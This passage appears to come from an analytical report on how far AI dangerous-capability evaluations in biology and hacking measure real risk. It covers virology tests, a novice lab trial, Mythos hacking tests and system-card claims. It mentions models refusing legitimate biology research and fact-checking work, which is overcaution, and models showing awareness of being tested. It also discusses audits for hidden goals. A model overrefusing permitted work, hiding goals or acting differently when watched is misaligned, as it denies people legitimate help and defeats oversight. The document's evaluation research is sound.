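| Benchmark of paid office work, to judge whether a model is worth using | Not yet in Phase I | Nobody has compared the scores with results in real offices |
| Any of these, to rank very different models or follow progress | No phase needed | Contamination and broken tasks can still distort the scores |

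## Which phase dangerous-capability evaluations have reached

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities find it even harder than benchmark makers to check the target condition independently, because nobody can let novices try to make a dangerous virus. Biology nevertheless has the most independent evidence, because researchers have tested 153 people on a harmless version of that task.

### Virology questions that models answer better than virologists

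In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed what eight AI developers had published about their biology evaluations. Of the three tests that developers used most, Ho and Berg judged the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), made by the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, to be by far the most informative about real danger. The test has 322 questions, some with images, about solving practical problems in virology experiments, including know-how that people normally pick up by working in a lab. It leaves out overtly hazardous material.

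Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing at random would be right at most one time in 16. The table combines scores from Ho and Berg, SecureBio, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

| Who answered | Questions right |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% |
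| Expert virologists with the internet | about 22% |
| Novices with the internet and models from the first half of 2025 | 27.7% |
| A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on its own, April 2026 | 52.0% |

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to METR. A year later GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test.

The gap between novices and experts is an easy Phase I comparison, since the novices were ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy. It also compares only people. A Phase I comparison of models would need one group known to help novices in a laboratory and another known not to, and nobody had those groups.

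Low scores on such tests are reassuring, for the reasons given under Phase II, but leading models no longer get low scores. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in biology benchmarks have stopped being informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized" to matter for real-world risk. The link between the scores and the danger therefore rests on theory rather than measured outcomes.

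### Novices who answer the questions with a model's help

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices can get the knowledge from the models. They recruited 57 people and gave them problems from eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The ten without a scientific background alternated between working with models and with the internet alone. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one task each under one of the two conditions.

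The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or about 3.4 times. The odds ratio is larger because it is always further from 1 than the ratio of the percentages. The effect is large by either measure, and novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

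The exception among those four was a test of general molecular biology, on which experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%. The best model working alone scored 49.2%, so the novices were evidently not getting all they could from the models.

On one long virology task, models didn't help novices, who scored 53% with them and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If so, much of the models' benefit on the other tasks may have come from helping novices find the right source. The evidence is thin, because the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

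This study can't serve as an independent check on the VCT, because the VCT was one of the eight outcomes it measured. The study shows that a novice can get answers from a model and submit them on a test. A biological attack would also require laboratory work, which nobody in the study did.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that Active Site, a non-profit research organisation, ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and each worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Before the assignment,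 all participants had four hours of training in using such models.

The participants had five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions. The virus they were to produce was harmless and can't multiply by itself. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used a model.

| Task | Internet only | With models |
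|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes accurately | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core task) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core task) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core task) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance. Five people completed all three core tasks without models and four did so with them. The risk ratio (the success rate with models divided by the rate without) is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could swing such a result. If two more people with models had succeeded, the ratio would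 have been 1.18.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered one, though it uses far more of the data. People with AI models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A modest benefit seems most likely, and a fivefold one very improbable.

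The participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and their belief that the models were helping declined between the second week and the last. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### What forecasters had expected

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. The group included 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

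| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate and the superforecasters' the most accurate, but the groups were so small that the differences between them are uncertain. The virologists mostly misjudged how often novices would succeed in general, with or without a model. Their two medians imply that models raise the success rate by a factor of 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4, whereas the superforecasters expected models to double it.

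These forecasts are some evidence of how far expert judgement can replace a trial. A panel of virologists judging a model's answers might well make the same kind of mistake, because virologists seem to find it hard to imagine how a beginner fails.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters saw the trial's results. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a later trial in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without. They did not think such a result was likely soon. Their median prediction of the success rate with models was 7% if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if somebody repeated it in 2030.

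### How good a reference standard the trial is

Like other uplift trials, this one is randomised but is not a Phase IV study. It can serve as a reference standard for the VCT because it directly measures whether models make novices more capable in the laboratory.

Whether the models of mid-2025 had the target condition depends on how much they must raise a novice's chance of finishing the core tasks. They did not raise it fivefold, but the trial by Hong and colleagues could not establish whether they doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and the actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A threshold in percentage points would have been easier to apply, since the trial's results exclude a gain of more than about 7 points for people like its participants.

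These participants were mostly undergraduates. A trained biologist can ask better questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer, so a model that barely helps a novice might help a biologist a lot. Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours questioning pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. They expected novices to get less help because the models tended to withhold practical details, but they remained concerned about expert users. METR notes that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

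Results from the harmless tasks could overstate or understate what an attacker could do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without being noticed, and it simplified some of the work. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks and would probably be more determined than a paid volunteer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

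The trial's results also no longer covered the newest models when the paper appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session. Four new leading models had come out while the trial was running, according to METR. The trial took four people more than a year to set up and cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT, which evaluators can rerun on each new model for very little.

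### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

How quickly the result goes out of date depends on why the models helped so little. One explanation is that laboratory work takes manual skill that text cannot supply. If so, better models would make little difference, and a trial from 2025 would still be a fair guide today. The other is that the models gave bad advice, in which case the result applies only until the advice improves.

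The original figures for assembling DNA seemed to favour the first explanation. Before starting the hands-on work, participants had to choose materials from a list and decide on a method. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people succeeded, so it looked as if 44 had known what to do but failed at the hands-on work.

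*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published in November. The participants' notebooks showed that many of the 56 had ordered the right materials along with others, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used wrong materials and another four used a wrong method. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked.

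Since 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate at the hands-on step could be as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had already made wrong choices on paper. Rodriguez and colleagues call the 41% an upper figure because some of the 31 might have failed at the bench even with the right choices.

Conversations with the models support the second explanation. The models often recommended wrong materials and responded poorly to badly worded questions. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect future trials to find more benefit.

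This also helps to explain how models could outscore virologists on the VCT and still fail to help. The VCT deliberately excludes general molecular biology, which includes assembling DNA, the step that stopped 31 people. A high VCT score was therefore not evidence about that step. There was some sign of the same weakness in the online study, where the molecular biology test was the one on which novices with models fell short of the experts.

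The reanalysis covers only one of the three core tasks, and SecureBio has some stake in the result because it made the VCT. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates, so the models' bad advice may have left people no worse off than a web search did. Better advice may still not be enough. Of the participants with models, 82% failed to produce the virus, and nobody has yet separated the failures caused by wrong choices from those caused by poor manual skill.

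Still, the trial gives little reason to rely on novices' lack of skill. More than half of the participants without models grew human cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills, and that inexperience is therefore a poor safeguard.

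No published trial appears to have tested 2026 models in a physical laboratory. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an evaluation in which GPT-6.2 Astra carried out simulated laboratory work. This is a further test of the model's knowledge, but it can't replace a trial in which people have to do the work.

### Hacking evaluations that prove their own positive results

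Evaluators can test hacking directly by having the model attack a machine they control. If the model writes an attack on a flaw in real software and the attack works, that proves the model can exploit the flaw, and no panel of experts has to confirm it. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. An equivalent test in biology would require making the virus.

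A positive result of this kind proves only what the model did, and evaluators can misread it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses a benchmark that gives a model the description of an old flaw and asks for code that uses it to crash the program. A model can sometimes crash the program through a different flaw, and Epoch AI suspects that the scoring doesn't fully prevent this. Such a crash shows that the model could crash the program, but not that it could exploit the flaw it was given.

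Epoch AI's June review also separates two abilities that news reports often merge. To measure how well models write attacks on known flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). It could not determine how large the advance was in finding unknown flaws. Among 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million worth of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

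A model can have a dangerous ability that older models also had, so showing that the ability is new requires a comparison with an older model on the same budget. The closest thing to a fair comparison came from curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already searched. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, but only one was real, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than the earlier tools had.

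The false reports about curl also show that a claim to have found a flaw can be wrong and somebody has to check it, whereas a working attack proves the flaw exists. Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models, partly, Epoch AI thinks, because it can try out an attack before it reports a flaw.

Negative results are harder to interpret than positive ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests on two simulated networks. The model captured the first, which imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to capture, in 3 of 10 attempts, but it failed on the second, which imitates an industrial plant. The institute warned that this failure didn't necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the office part of the network. The model's scores were also still rising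 when the runs reached their computing limit.

The warning was justified, as a newer version later cleared all of the institute's simulations, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports. According to Epoch AI, it completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. Ten failures in ten attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%, and an attacker may need to succeed only once.

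The simulated networks were also easier to attack than many real ones, because they had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

A proven ability also does not show how much harm will follow. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that, after a month, the early alarm looked exaggerated. That month is weak evidence either way, because Anthropic had kept the model from the general public and attackers had little chance to use it.

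### Acting before Phase III

When a model outscores every virologist on a test, its developer has to decide what to do without knowing whether the score means the model is dangerous. Anthropic faced this choice in May 2025. It released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Ho and Berg found the published evidence of danger weak but still considered the decision "largely justified".

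Their position is consistent because an unnecessary safeguard does far less harm than a missing one. A company can loosen an unnecessary safeguard within weeks, but nobody can undo a pandemic or take back model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The forecasts above allow a rough calculation. If a model that greatly helps novices raises the yearly chance of a disastrous outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%, and the outbreak does $1 trillion of damage, the added risk costs $4 billion a year on average. If the early evidence leaves only a 10% chance that the model helps novices this much, and the safeguards would prevent half of the added harm, they are worth $200 million a year.

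All of these inputs are uncertain, and the forecasters' percentages are opinions. Still, the calculation shows that a 10% chance of danger can be enough to justify a precaution, so a developer does not have to wait for a Phase III study to establish that the danger is probable.

Another reason to act early, METR argues, is that safeguards take months to build and should be ready before a trial shows that they are needed. In its view, waiting for a trial can be tolerable if the developer can tighten the safeguards later and misuse in the meantime is unlikely. This exception covers models that people use through the company's own service, but not models whose weights are public.

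The first argument against refusals is that they can block legitimate work. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that in September, Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds to research a method for preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. Four leading models with public weights all answered. A molecular biologist gave the best two reports 85% and the one from the older Claude Opus 5 75%. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes using AI agents to check the facts in a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model refused at some point, and Turner ended up doing the checking by hand.

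These two people's experiences don't show how common such refusals are. The first example raises a more serious objection, that a precaution by one company achieves little if the same help is available elsewhere. The researcher lost some time, and somebody with bad intentions could have switched models just as easily. The $200 million figure is based on the assumption that the safeguards would prevent half of the harm. If most people with bad intentions went to another model, the true figure would be far lower.

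Safeguards can also fail when there is no competitor. In the online study, 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign that the safeguards had caused them trouble. That was in 2025, and some participants had experience testing models, but a safeguard that doesn't hold back novices burdens honest users without protecting anyone.

Precautions based on early-phase evidence may also never end. Models are unlikely to start scoring below virologists again, so if a high score is enough to trigger a restriction, every later model will trigger it too, and the restriction will no longer depend on the evaluation. Only a better reference standard could justify lifting it, and a developer that has already decided to restrict its models has less reason to pay for one.

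On balance, the case for acting early is strong for an irreversible release, even with only Phase I or II evidence. It is weaker for a filter on a commercial service, because the developer can correct the mistake of filtering too much or too little, and the filter burdens researchers immediately. In both cases, acting early helps only if the safeguard works, which a score on a biology test cannot show.

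### The verdict for biology and for hacking

By the placing procedure, the VCT has partly reached Phase III as a guide to whether a model would help a novice in the laboratory. Active Site's trial measured the condition independently of the score, and the forecasts confirm that its outcome was uncertain beforehand. But the trial contributes only one subject, because participants could switch freely between three companies' models and it has a single result for all the models together.

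Hong and colleagues also chose the models for the trial partly because they had scored well on the VCT, and no low-scoring model went through the same expensive check. The trial therefore cannot be used to estimate sensitivity, and it provides at most one case for estimating specificity. The high score was a false alarm if only a fivefold gain counts as dangerous, but the question is still open if a doubling counts. There is no reference result for the models of late 2026, and the reanalysis gives good reason not to apply the 2025 result to them.

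How hacking evaluations fit the four phases depends on the result. If a model successfully attacks real software, no further phase is needed to establish that it can carry out that attack. Failed attempts have not yet reached Phase I, because evaluators cannot independently identify models that lack the ability and so have no known non-cases for comparison. Success on a simulated network falls in between, because it proves the ability against weak defences, but no published study compares scores on these simulations with what models can do against networks that people are defending. The AI Security Institute plans to add defenders to its simulations, which will make successes more informative but leave failures just as hard to interpret.

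## Stating what the evidence supports and choosing the next study

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes how they tested the model and what they concluded. Some of these conclusions go beyond what the tests support. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends two questions that biology students learn to ask about research papers: what did the researchers actually measure, and which claims does that support?

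In one of Batalis's examples, treated cells contain less of a certain protein than untreated cells. The measurement is correct, but it doesn't show whether the treatment suppresses production of the protein or makes the cells break it down faster. Similarly, a model that can find errors planted in laboratory protocols may not be able to help someone work out why a real experiment failed.

### What each phase allows an evaluator to write

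The table gives an answer to the second question for each phase, using invented figures for an audit that looks for hidden goals. The first row covers evaluations that have not reached Phase I.

| Phase reached | Sentence the evidence permits | Overstatement it invites | Cheapest study that would move it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | This model's suspicion score was 2 out of 10 | This model has no hidden goal | Audit a few models with planted goals and matched models without them |
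| I | Models with planted goals score higher than matched models without them | The audit detects hidden goals | Choose a cut-off on half of the models, then count right and wrong verdicts on the other half |
| II | If ordinary models resemble the planted ones and 2% have a hidden goal, 16% of flags will be right | A flagged model probably has a hidden goal | Audit the next models due for release, then give the expensive check to all flagged models and a random sample of cleared ones |
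| III | Among models awaiting release at these companies, the audit caught 80% of hidden goals and cleared 90% of the other models | The audit makes releases safer | Let a lottery decide which products get the audit first, and count incidents in both groups |
| IV | Products that went through the audit had fewer incidents than similar products that did not | The audit will prevent incidents anywhere | Repeat the trial at a company with different safeguards |

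The cheapest next study is worth running only if some possible result would change a decision. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model scored about 61% on both the Virology Capabilities Test and a revised version that is harder to pass using shortcuts. A third version of the test would probably not change how OpenAI restricts the model, but a laboratory trial with current models might, because it could show whether models with such scores provide practical help.

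### Three claims from recent system cards

Two of the claims come from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), whose biology section Turner quotes at length. In the EUREKA-Bench evaluation, the model has to develop new methods for predicting things like a protein's stability or which bacteria a virus can infect. OpenAI scores each method's accuracy and novelty separately. It is ultimately interested in open-ended scientific creativity, which could lead to dangerous research that is hard to foresee, and believes that this measurement "is a useful proxy for this capability".

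OpenAI measured how well the model invents prediction methods in one field. The description that Turner quotes includes no independent measure of creativity, so the benchmark has not reached Phase I. An accurate claim would read: "The model developed accurate and novel prediction methods. We expect, but have not yet shown, that this reflects wider scientific creativity." OpenAI calls the evaluation exploratory, but readers who see only the score will miss that.

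To reach Phase I, OpenAI could ask biologists to rate the originality of several models' proposals for an unrelated, harmless research problem, without seeing the models' EUREKA-Bench scores. If the most original models scored no higher on the benchmark than equally capable but unoriginal ones, it would be a poor proxy for originality.

For the second claim, OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous ideas out of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

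This sentence needs no rewriting, because the words "in our tests" limit it to what the experts saw. In their next sentence, they drop that limit and say that the model struggles to combine known concepts into new threats. That sentence should read, "With minimal prompts, we got few creative or novel threat scenarios from the model," because a skilled attacker would prompt the model differently and for longer.

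The experts' judgement has not reached Phase I either, since the account doesn't indicate that they tried the same prompts on a model known to be good at this. A cheap and safe first check would be to mix ideas from specialists, novices and the model on a harmless topic, remove the names, and see whether the experts rate the specialists' ideas higher than the novices'. If they don't, their low opinion of the model's ideas is weak evidence that those ideas are poor.

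The third claim is about Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card on an exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Anthropic concluded that the model is "highly capable of supporting literature review and computational analysis", but poor at judging novelty and which technical details matter.

In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 said so in the other. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Both results are opinions about what would have happened without the model, which nobody observed. Such opinions can be wrong, as in METR's first trial, where programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed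 them down.

Mowshowitz quotes no results from people working without the model, so the exercise resembles an uplift trial with no control group, and the claim has not reached Phase I. An accurate version would be: "Most participants believed that they could not have finished in time without the model, and graders agreed that it had saved many days." Anthropic already runs the exercise on successive models, so at little extra cost it could give half of the participants an older model or only the internet, without telling the graders which participants had which. If it did this with several models, it would learn which ones help experts and which don't, and could use these as known cases and non-cases for testing cheaper evaluations.

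The exercise also lacks a published cut-off. Anthropic's next biology threshold, CB-2, applies to a model that could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new weapon. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asks what number would have crossed it. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which is reassuring, but readers can't tell whether a 5 would have led to a different decision.

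Developers sometimes claim no more than their evidence supports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that a version with reduced safety training scored within the range for a harmful-manipulation threshold on a test of influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated people. This is a fair reading of a positive result on an easy test, but Anthropic should be just as cautious about a low score against simulated people. Otherwise, it will dismiss only the alarming results.

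### When a result expires

A patient's BNP reading from last year is a poor guide to the heart's condition today, but a good study of the test's accuracy can stay useful for much longer. People who evaluate AI similarly have both results for particular models and studies of how often the evaluation is right. When something changes, they need to check whether each still applies.

| Change | Evidence that survives | Evidence to gather again |
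|---|---|---|
| New model version | Accuracy studies, if the new model resembles those they covered | The model's own results, and the accuracy studies if it recognises tests more often or learned in a different way |
| Better tools or prompting | Proof that the model can do something | Failures, and estimates of how much the model helps people |
| Changed safeguards | Ability measured without safeguards | Refusal rates, attempts to get round the safeguards, and forecasts of behaviour in use |
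| New user group | What the model can do on its own | How much it helps these users, how many of them intend harm, and how often filters are wrong about them |
| Leaked test questions | Low scores, and the scores of models trained before the leak | High scores of later models, on fresh questions, and any cut-off based on the old ones |

A result should name the exact model version, because a new version is not always obvious from the name. In August 2026, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI distinguished the two by month in the system card.

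A judgement about one model can carry over to a new model if the two are similar enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model below CB-2, partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic tested the new model for both, so the argument is sound for one step, but it can fail over many. If each version is 10% better than the last, the model is 61% better after five new versions, although no single comparison looked alarming. Evaluators should compare each new model with the last one that had the full study as well as with its predecessor. Mowshowitz also worries that one of these small steps will turn out to be a large one and that Anthropic's method will miss it.

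A new model can also make an old test less accurate. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI is losing ground. That is plausible but unproven until OpenAI tests whether the greater awareness changed the model's behaviour.

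A model that fails a test can still pass with better tools or different settings, but neither can disprove an ability it has already shown. For the August update, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning effort, because most people use the model that way, and its capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Both choices are reasonable, but paying users also got a slider for reasoning effort, and the safety results don't automatically apply to those who turn it up.

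In SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, changing the safeguards had little effect on measured virology capability but a large effect on refusals. Four variants with different safeguards but the same underlying training all scored between about 59% and 62% on the Virology Capabilities Test when SecureBio excluded refused answers. With the external filters off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all of them.

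The variants with full safeguards had refused every such request from the start, so the early result concerned only what would happen if somebody got past the filters. One test of ability was enough for all four variants, but each needed its own test of refusals. Claude Fable 5 also needs a new test of refusals, because Anthropic loosened its filters in August. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the new filters still block work such as virology and toxicology, but tests of the old filters can't confirm that they do so reliably.

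A new user group can make a filter less accurate even if the filter and the model stay the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one model with different safeguards and says that organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos through recently expanded programmes. Virologists' harmless questions look much more like an attacker's than the general public's do. A filter tested on the public would therefore probably raise more false alarms among virologists, as the BNP test did among breathless patients with healthy ventricles.

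Keeping test answers out of training data is easier than fixing a test after they leak. For Bio-Probe, a test in which a model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. No model can have read these results in training, but 21 is a small number, and the questions will lose their value once the academics publish.

Evaluators can also spoil a comparison by improving the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company had changed its method of simulating deployment too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. OpenAI could have avoided this by running both the old and new methods for one release, as SecureBio did with the two versions of its virology test.

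A small check is often enough to decide whether to repeat a large accuracy study. Suppose a grader that judges single responses was right 90% of the time in its original study. When a new model arrives, experts check 50 of the grader's verdicts, chosen at random, and order a new study if at least 10 are wrong. If the grader is still 90% accurate, they have only a 2% chance of ordering the study needlessly. If its accuracy has fallen to 75%, they have an 84% chance of ordering one. This check doesn't work for an audit that judges whole models, because there aren't 50 new models to check.

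### Whether the phases have to come in order

The last column of the first table treats the phases as steps to complete in order, and medical researchers have objected to this. Lijmer and colleagues reviewed 19 such schemes and concluded that they are useful for sorting studies but don't set a necessary order. They describe evaluation as a cycle in which developers improve a test, find new uses for it and return to earlier questions when problems appear. They also point out that Fryback and Thornbury never meant their six levels as a sequence, although many readers took them that way.

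According to Lijmer and colleagues, Hunink and Krestin argued in 2002 that accuracy studies of medical imaging often come too late to influence decisions when the technology changes fast. They said researchers should develop, assess and introduce the technology at the same time.

Both objections are stronger for AI. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after testing began, which was too little time for an eight-week laboratory trial. The work was also cyclical, because the testers found a fault, OpenAI changed the model, and the testers tested it again.

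The objections about order are correct, but the questions still aren't interchangeable. A randomised trial may show that products that went through an evaluation had fewer incidents, but not how many hazardous products the evaluation missed. A Phase I study done after such a trial still tests only clear-cut cases. An evaluator can answer the questions in any order, or several at once, as long as each claim rests on a study that could answer its question.

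Lijmer and colleagues also accept a fixed order for the first studies of a new test. They think it makes sense to start with small studies of selected groups and pay for expensive ones only if the results are good. But they reject the idea that researchers must then work through every later level, such as effects on doctors' thinking and treatment choices, before measuring patients' health.

The cost of a Phase I study indicates when to start with one. If it costs *c*, a Phase III study costs *C*, and a share *q* of new tests would fail Phase I, then starting with Phase I saves money on average when

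$$c < qC.$$

If Phase I costs $5,000 and Phase III costs $500,000, running Phase I first saves money on average if more than one test in a hundred would fail it. This assumes that a test that fails Phase I is useless, which may not be true if the planted cases are unrealistic.

Researchers can reasonably skip the early phases when uncertain cases already come with a trustworthy answer. Someone testing a code grader, for example, can start with changes that maintainers are about to review anyway. Skipping Phase III can make sense when no reference standard exists but incidents are common enough to count, as with office assistants that send messages to the wrong people. A company can then randomise the evaluation and measure the incidents directly, although finding no difference would be hard to explain. Phase IV is unnecessary when a correct result leads to a repair that engineers can check.

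An approaching release date is a reason to take precautions based on early evidence, but that evidence is still below Phase III. The developer can release the model with extra safeguards, state the evidence's phase in the system card and continue the slower study. The results may arrive too late for that model, but they can still show how far to trust the same evaluation on the next one.
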